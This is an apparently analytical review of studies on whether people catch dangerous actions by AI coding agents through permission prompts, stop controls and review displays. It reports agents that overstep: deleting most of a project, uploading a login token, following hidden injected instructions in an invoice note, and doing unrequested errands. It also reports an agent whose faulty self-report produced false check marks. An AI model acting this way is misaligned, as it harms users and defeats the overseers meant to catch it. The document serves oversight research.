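The data also show signs of fatigue. Chrome users ignored the most common type of certificate error 82% of the time and expired certificates, which were less common, 57% of the time. They also clicked past the common type faster. But people may be more surprised by an expired certificate, because it usually appears on a site that worked before. Across all certificate warnings in Chrome, 47% of users who turned back had decided within 3.5 seconds, while 47% of those who continued had decided within 1.5 seconds, which is enough time to recognise a familiar warning but hardly enough to read it.

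### What approval rates can and can't show

The 93% approval rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's permission prompts dates from March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and said this suggests many users approve reflexively instead of reviewing each command. That may well be right, but the figure alone doesn't establish it, because Anthropic also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic published the August figure in an announcement promoting an automated alternative to the prompts.

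Suppose that 30 in 1,000 requests should be refused. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a careless user who refuses 30 at random, of which on average only about one should be refused. If only 10 in 1,000 should be refused, a 97% approval rate would mean that users are refusing too many.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer bad proposals. The two figures may also cover different users or different kinds of prompt. In addition, rules approve some commands automatically. If users create these rules for the commands they always approve, the prompts they still see should include a larger share of doubtful ones, which would tend to lower the approval rate.

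Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They could hardly reject that many plans without reading any of them, so people who click through commands are capable of objecting. Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and there are far fewer of them than commands. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, so the gap doesn't show how much more carefully they read plans.

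Planting a dangerous request gives much stronger evidence of whether users are paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer planted requests after answering many prompts.

### When users stop the prompts altogether

People who are tired of prompts can stop them by setting an *allow-rule*, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Wang and colleagues found approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined. They warn that choosing "always allow" gradually widens what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again.

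Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python. Rules for such programs are nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python script can delete files just as `rm` can. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

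These figures are better evidence of frustration than the approval rate, because users have to do something to avoid the prompts. But they don't prove that the users are careless, since someone running the agent in an isolated copy of a project, with nothing valuable in reach, might sensibly allow everything. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports, but nobody can calculate the risk without knowing how many people use automatic approval safely.

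A mistaken allow-rule is also harder to reverse than a careless click. A user who approves one request without reading it can still read the next, but a rule keeps approving requests after the user has forgotten about it. In one of the reports, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

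## Do people refuse a dangerous request when an AI agent asks for approval?

Approval rates alone can't show whether people would refuse a dangerous request, so experimenters deliberately include a request that any attentive person should refuse. Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026, and other researchers have since tested people who knew that some requests would be bad.

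### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment created only for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

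The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
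| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance matters little. The 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%.

The table also suggests that people would add little as a second check. If a tester had reviewed every command that the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Perhaps some of the commands that the classifier allowed also looked harmless to testers. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and one or two unusual commands could produce this pattern.

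Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, and keeping the early refusal rate throughout would have raised refusals only from 143 to about 179. Fatigue within the session therefore explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, though they may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts.

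### Were the testers careless?

The testers were paid to work in someone else's environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so the task probably didn't feel very risky to them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* monitored agents more closely when a task felt riskier. Some testers may have read and understood the command but approved it because they assumed the study was safe. Anthropic doesn't report any follow-up questions that would distinguish these testers from those who never read the command.

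It is also unclear how many testers could have judged the command if they had read it. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog. Someone who tests websites for a living may never have used a command line.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, which is how often they refused harmless prompts. If they also refused 13.6% of those, their d′ (how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones) would be zero. It would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse, and about 1.2 if they refused 1%. The 143 refusals could therefore come from people who were guessing, or from people who had a fair ability to spot danger but rarely refused anything.

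Fatigue may not explain the fall from 17% to 5% either. Suppose 17% of testers read every prompt and always refuse a dangerous one, while the rest never read any. Reading takes time, so the careful testers get through fewer prompts and might make up only 5% of those who reach the 50th. The refusal rate would then fall even though nobody's behaviour had changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign testers to get the dangerous prompt early or late, and count everyone assigned to each group. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

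Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and a gap of 800 to 6 is too large to depend on the choice of statistical test. But Anthropic chose the commands, and a classifier's score depends heavily on which commands it is tested on. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't check some file edits. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

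### When the dangerous request looks ordinary

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a real dangerous command may look routine. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. An approval request for that upload could have looked like one for any other file transfer.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that are dangerous only because of what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name doesn't show that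 the file contains raw rows.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens:

- The *conventional* screen gave a short description of the next action.
- The *action-grounded* screen added the exact details of the action.
- The *chronological log* also showed the user's original restriction and every earlier step in time order.
- The *Cumulative Consent Ledger* contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the relevant steps and combined their effect in one statement above the buttons.

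In the invoice example, according to the ledger, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the information with the restriction.

After two practice rounds, each person judged six harmless requests and six dangerous ones, for a total of 960 decisions. For each screen, the table shows how many of the 120 harmless and 120 dangerous requests people approved. The last two columns give d′ and the criterion c, both calculated from those counts. A higher c means people were more reluctant to refuse.

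| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Action-grounded | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With the conventional screen, people refused 45.0% of the dangerous requests and 8.3% of the harmless ones, so

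d′ = z(45.0%) − z(8.3%) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26

c = −½ (−0.126 − 1.383) ≈ 0.75

With the ledger, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%, so

d′ = z(75.8%) − z(14.2%) = 0.701 + 1.073 ≈ 1.77

c = −½ (0.701 − 1.073) ≈ 0.19

These figures are approximate because they pool the decisions of 20 people, which tends to make d′ look lower than it is for a typical individual.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

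People with the ledger were better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones (d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77) and more willing to refuse requests (c fell from 0.75 to 0.19). If only c had changed, we estimate that they would have refused about 67% of the dangerous requests instead of 45%, and about 21% of the harmless ones. If only d′ had changed, they would have refused about 55% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The greater willingness to refuse therefore seems to account for most of the increase in dangerous requests refused, while the better judgement limited refusals of harmless ones.

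The improvement in judgement is also less certain than it looks in the table. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ would run from about zero to 1.1. They aren't independent, because each person made 12 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Hossain and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned people to the screens at random.

The log is the fairest comparison for the ledger because both contain the same facts, but the ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for task type and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger cut approvals of dangerous requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Most of the improvement over the conventional screen came from giving people the evidence at all. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps,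 people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with either screen.

The extra evidence takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional screen, 39 with the log and 33 with the ledger. People also rated the log and the ledger as much more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, and few users are likely to accept that.

The participants also had correct statements to rely on. In a separate test without people, the software that finds the relevant history detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer may see a reassuring summary of a dangerous action. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

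### Errands nobody asked for

An agent can also overstep by doing something useful that the user never requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

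One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far and 94.1% of the required ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.81 and a bias toward approving (c) of about 0.66. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

Approval varied widely between actions. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would be pleased about the phone call, so counting its approval as a miss is a bit harsh. Excluding the call lowers the average approval rate to 32% across the other six actions.

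For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the required actions, which left 10 prompts, 7 of them for actions that went too far. The group approved 46.1% of the requests for those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

The remaining 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far. Overall, the share of such actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to approve every action.

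Yan can't explain this strange result. Perhaps people who chose "ask" felt they had already taken a precaution. People in this group saw a prompt only if their own rule called for one, so the 66.8% rate isn't directly comparable with the others. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. People in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

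### A game with 409,000 decisions

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players made about 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 runs, and about 34% of the commands were threats. This isn't a controlled study. The players were volunteers who knew what to look for, many of them presumably programmers from the forum Hacker News, where the game attracted attention. The large numbers are useful mainly for comparing one command with another.

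Players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to erase everything on the computer. They approved 35% of the commands that went beyond the task, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the passwords for a cloud account. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever the project's settings file defines as "analyze". In this case it would send data to an outside server, as the agent's log showed just above the prompt. Players seem to have judged the command by its familiar name.

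Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them also blocked more than a fifth of the safe commands. Only 21% of players caught every threat without doing so. Another 7% approved every command.

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies give very different answers to what sounds like the same question:

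| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional screen | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% | Varied by command |

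Harder commands can't easily explain why Anthropic's testers refused so few. The testers refused 13.6% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, while the game's players refused about 88% of the obviously destructive commands. The danger should also have been easier to spot for the testers than for the people who had to work out what was in report.csv.

People's expectations probably matter much more. The reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues only had to judge requests, and half of the requests were dangerous, so after a few rounds they would expect more dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and met one dangerous prompt among possibly dozens of harmless ones. People tend to miss rare targets even when they are looking for them, and nobody had told the testers to look for one.

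A change of criterion alone could produce the whole gap. If a group had the same d′ as the people who used the conventional screen (1.26) but was much more reluctant to refuse (a c of 1.73 instead of 0.75), it would refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests, exactly the testers' rate, and about 0.9% of harmless ones. The testers may therefore have been as able to spot danger as the reviewers. Or most of them may never have read the prompt, in which case their ability to judge it didn't affect their decisions. The data include no false-alarm rate or follow-up question, so they fit both explanations.

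Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to how a programmer absorbed in a task responds to an unexpected dangerous prompt, although someone working on their own files might be more careful. The other studies are more useful for comparing screens. The ledger's benefit probably won't carry over in full to this situation, because a person who doesn't read a one-line prompt may not read a page of evidence either. Nobody has yet tested a screen like the ledger with a single unannounced danger.

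### What developers do on their own projects

Surveys suggest that the testers weren't unusual. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They may assume that reviewing the finished code will catch any problem, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

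Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because developers who give agents more freedom run into more incidents, so the finding doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it does suggest that hearing about accidents isn't enough to make people read the prompts.

Some evidence also comes from Anthropic's review of real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Severe here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

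So dangerous actions do get past people outside the laboratory, but these percentages don't show how often. They are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and users chose which mode to work in. Some actions in the manual sessions may also have run under an allow-rule, without anyone seeing a prompt to refuse.

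## Do people stop an AI agent when nothing asks them to?

An approval request at least prompts the user to make a decision. When an agent carries on without asking, as Claude Code mostly does in auto mode, users have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, judge that it is worth stopping the agent, and find a way to do so.

### Is there a stop control?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the features of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

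These counts describe the documentation, which may not match the products. Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test how the agents behave. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A product might therefore have a stop button that its documentation doesn't mention, and a documented button might be slow or unreliable.

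On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Suppose a company has one agent that sorts invoices and another that answers customers. An employee who is slightly worried about the invoices would have to stop the customer service agent too, so they would probably wait until they were sure something was wrong.

People also need to see what the agent is doing. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and another six show a summary of their reasoning. On six platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent without anyone involved, so there may be nobody at the screen to press a button.

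### How often people interrupt

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected logs from programmers who had agreed to record their sessions with coding agents in public projects. They first released the data in April 2026, and by September they had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. They analysed interruptions only in Claude Code.

Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and replying. In one case, a user asked the agent to change a README file, which describes a project, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

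The rate ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. However, the dataset includes a session only if the user saved some work from it. Someone who stops an agent and discards everything may not be counted, so the true rate could be higher.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and try to start carrying it out. Claude Code normally asks users to approve a plan before it starts, so some of these users were probably answering that request rather than interrupting unprompted.

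McCain and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude Code in February 2026. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, as Blockchain News reports. Users with 750 sessions also approved every action automatically more often, in more than 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users.

These two trends can fit together because, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. However, the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they step in every time it is needed. The Decoder plays down the increase, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

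More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer oversight, because someone who approves everything automatically has lost the chance to say no at a prompt. Suppose a turn contains five approval requests and the user refuses 3% of requests, the overall rate Anthropic reported in August. The chance that the user refuses at least one is

1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14%

If this user switches to automatic approval, they no longer get requests to refuse. Even if they then interrupt 9% of turns instead of 5%, they object to the agent less often overall, counting both refusals and interruptions. The number of requests per turn is invented, and the argument fails if Anthropic counted refusals as interruptions.

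Experience may not be the cause either. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, and they may give it longer tasks with more chances to go wrong. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, says part of the shift may reflect users changing the settings to match their preferences.

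### Why the studies disagree about agents that stop themselves

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, citing Anthropic's study, reports that Claude Code does this twice as often as people interrupt it. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked a question in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the low figure surprising.

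The studies may have counted different kinds of questions. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only those that Claude Code asks through a special tool, which shows the user a set of options. This would exclude a question at the end of an ordinary reply, such as "Should I update the tests as well?", even though the agent has also stopped to ask. If Anthropic counted such questions, its figure would be higher.

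The tasks may also have differed. Harder tasks give an agent more to ask about, so Anthropic's ratio might apply only to difficult work. The typical turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, according to jc-aiwiki. This suggests the tasks or the definition of a turn differed. Most SWE-chat sessions are also more recent, and Claude Code may have changed in the meantime.

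The most likely main reason for the gap in agent questions seems to be that the two studies counted questions differently. People interrupted at roughly similar rates in both, so the cause must mainly affect the agent's questions. A different mix of users would probably have changed the interruption rate too.

### What an interruption rate leaves out

Neither study shows how often people should have stopped the agent and didn't. Suppose two programmers each work through 1,000 turns and interrupt 45 of them, including 5 where nothing was wrong:

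| | Turns that needed a stop | Stopped correctly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programmer | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Second programmer | 200 | 40 | 160 |

Both have an interruption rate of 4.5%, but the first catches 80% of the problems and the second catches 20%. To tell them apart, researchers would have to review the uninterrupted turns or plant mistakes.

SWE-chat offers some indirect evidence. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of its finished turns, which is about ten times as often as they objected while it was working. A language model labelled these objections, and some only supplied missing information, so not all of them were responses to mistakes that someone could have stopped.

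Waiting for an agent to finish its turn before objecting is often sensible. If a turn lasts 20 seconds and the user notices a problem halfway through, interrupting saves only 10 seconds. Programmers can also usually discard bad code before it does any harm. The same habit would be dangerous with an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because objecting afterwards doesn't undo those actions.

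The average rate is also weak evidence about long runs, where an early stop would save the most. In SWE-chat, 90% of turns ended within a minute and a half, and one in 1,000 lasted at least 55 minutes. Short turns dominate the average, so people could stop the agent much more or less often in long turns while barely changing it.

Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to count possible security flaws. When the agent had written more than 99% of the saved code, the scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Users interrupted the agent at similar rates in both cases. They may have overlooked flaws in the agent's code, but a security flaw usually isn't visible while the agent is working. The projects may also have differed in other ways.

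### Noticing a fault without a signal

*Looks Fine to Me* shows more clearly what people miss, because the researchers planted the defects. The 36 programmers fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had a hidden one. They judged the agent's code when it was already in the file, so the experiment tests whether they noticed a problem, not whether they would have stopped the agent in time.

They didn't miss the others for lack of activity. The researchers traced what people did in each task:

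| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after recognising it this way | 26 |

The other two fixes came from a general check and from reading the code.

Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. To find the bug, a programmer would have to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. Someone could run several tests, see them all pass and reasonably feel they had been careful.

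In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect (79%), they still rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A user this confident has no obvious reason to press a stop button. People spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so it doesn't prove that slower checking leads to better results.

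People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than their confidence. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, 10 said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed the defect, and one said the opposite. Asking "How carefully did you check this?" might therefore reveal more than asking "Are you confident?", although nobody in the study used the answers to prompt a second check.

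### Does one failure make people more careful?

Each round of the experiment also included a task where the agent's code failed the supplied tests and a comment explained the problem. The researchers expected this to make people more suspicious of what came next.

People fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when a correctly completed task came in between. One success might have been enough to restore their trust. An interviewee in an earlier part of the research similarly said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

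The 9% figure is weak evidence, however, because it comes from only six people. It is also too low for the simplest explanation, which is that the visible failure made people careful for a while and the effect then wore off. In that case, they should have returned to about 39%, the share of hidden defects people fixed before any visible failure in the round. A correct task might have made them much less careful than they were at the start, but it seems more likely that chance made the gap look larger than it is.

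The tasks varied widely in difficulty, and people fixed 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. The difference between the two groups was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but with so few people, the adjustment can't remove much of the doubt.

Overall, people fixed about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The counts don't quite match these rates, since 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 add up to 13 of 35, or 37%. One task more or less would barely change the overall comparison, but a second success in the group of 11 would double that group's rate to 18%.

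A visible failure may briefly make people more careful, but designers shouldn't rely on this effect. A coding agent could easily make an obvious mistake in the morning, complete a dozen tasks correctly, and then make a serious mistake in the afternoon.

### Can a better display help people find the problem?

A user who wants to check what an agent did in a finished run may have to read pages of actions and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to make this checking easier. They ran three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

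In the first study, people started three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six, the agent had guessed the child's ticket price because it couldn't find it. Only three people noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other got no signal but happened to be watching at the right moment.

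Even people who noticed something odd didn't always act. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers built a new display for the last study. It listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the relevant evidence. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

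People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Across all answers, people judged 37 of 48 correctly (77%) with the new display, only two more than with the old one (35 of 48, or 73%).

The averages in the paper imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They also rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, which accounts for the new display's two extra correct judgements. The new display may have saved time, though the sample is too small to be sure, and there is no sign that it helped people catch more errors.

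The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. Some of those marks were wrong because the display relied on the agent's own account of what it had done.

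Designers could still use such a list to show people where to look. But a check mark should mean that something other than the agent has confirmed the result, because a check mark from a mistaken agent can reassure the person who is supposed to catch the mistake.

### Watching only what the agent does

Participants in the Microsoft studies mostly looked at finished work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people could object while watching a recording of an agent using manipulative websites, but they tended to accept what it did unless something surprised them.

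The people watching the websites almost always checked an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. They saw few requests and had no other work to do, which may help explain why they seemed to do much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands.

Between those requests, people often watched what the agent was doing. Some looked only at the product the agent selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Two people inspected only the tab the agent had opened. Pilots show a similar narrowing of attention, called attentional tunnelling.

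The layout may have added to the problem. The agent's written plan was on one side of the screen and its actions were on the other. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to work out for themselves why the agent made its choices. Following the agent may have left them little attention for the website.

Whether watching the agent helped depended on the kind of manipulation. People avoided a harmful pre-selected setting 80% of the time when watching the agent and 33% when working alone. But they avoided unnecessary registration 25% of the time when watching and 40% when working alone. Each figure comes from only 10 or 12 people, so small differences mean little. Many people thought it was normal for a website to require an account, so they saw no reason to object when the agent created one.

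### Attention during short waits

Many users don't watch the agent at all. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* would give the agent an instruction, do something else and come back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

Short waits may encourage this. A turn of 20 or 45 seconds is too short to start another serious task but long enough to check a message. If the message takes a minute to answer, the agent will finish before the user looks back, and the user will have missed every chance to interrupt it.

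Longer waits give people more reason to leave. Most participants in Microsoft's first study wanted to do other work while the agent ran, largely because it was slow. One said that people sometimes "disassociate" while an AI tool is working and then wonder what happened. Another found it hard to go back through the agent's steps after missing something as it happened.

This makes a stop button least useful when the agent works longest. Anthropic's study found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong, and doing so would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

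Some people in *Looks Fine to Me* deliberately left an agent's low-priority work unchecked to save effort, which is sensible if a mistake would be easy to find and repair later. Others said that when they were busy, they might not realise they had stopped paying attention. The logs would look the same for both groups, with no interruptions.

### Why people put off stopping

People who do notice something may still hesitate, because stopping can cost them unfinished work and they might find that nothing was wrong.

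Suppose an agent has worked for an hour and the user suspects that it is about to do damage that would take three hours to repair. An *emergency stop* ends the run and discards the hour's work. If the suspicion is right, stopping saves 180 minutes of repairs. If it is wrong, stopping wastes 60 minutes. With p as the probability that the suspicion is right, stopping is worthwhile when

p × 180 > (1 − p) × 60

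which means that p has to be above 25%.

A *temporary pause* keeps the work and lets the agent continue afterwards. The user loses only the time it takes to look, but the pause helps only if they find the problem. In Microsoft's last study, people took about four minutes to find an error and caught about half of them. With those figures, pausing is worthwhile when

p × 0.5 × 180 > 4

so p has to be above about 4%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of trouble should therefore pause the agent but not use the emergency stop. If the emergency stop is the only control, the sensible choice is to let the agent carry on, and in one case out of ten it will do the damage.

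People's behaviour fits this reasoning to some extent. In SWE-chat, users often interrupted just as the agent was moving from planning to action, before it had changed any code, when they had little to lose by stopping it. But the plan also gave them something to read and respond to. None of these studies varied how much people would lose by stopping the agent, so they can't show how much that loss deters them.

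In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, several people wanted to go back to the step where the agent went wrong, change something and let it continue from there. Some also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting. Both options would make it easier for people to act on a small doubt.

A pause can't replace an emergency stop. If the agent pauses only after finishing its current step, and that step deletes a database, the pause comes too late. An emergency stop has to take effect immediately, even if work is lost. It also has to leave the system in a safe state, because an agent halted halfway through moving files could leave some of them missing from both the old and new locations.

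Emergency stops and pauses therefore need different tests. For an emergency stop, the important measure is how much the agent still does after someone presses the button. For a pause, researchers could use the handback rate from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* to measure how often people let the agent continue.

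## Once people notice a signal, how quickly and how often do they act on it?

Researchers have measured responses to signals most thoroughly in automated driving. On a motorway, a highly automated car can drive itself while the driver reads or plays a game, but it sometimes encounters situations it can't handle, such as missing lane markings or a crashed vehicle. It then issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a symbol, for the driver to resume control.

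*Takeover time* runs from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. The *time budget* is how long the driver has before the car reaches the obstacle or a situation it can't handle. A driver who needs 9 seconds can take over within a time budget of 12 seconds, but not within one of 7.

### Looking up, taking hold and understanding the situation

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they know what is happening around them. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed these steps separately for 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. The researchers wanted a task that was hard to put down, so one group played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. Another group read articles on a tablet, a third watched the road, and a fourth drove without automation. Each person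 faced five situations in which the car signaled them to take over or, if they were already driving, gave a warning.

The table shows how long it took until 90% of the most distracted drivers had completed each step.

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
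| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

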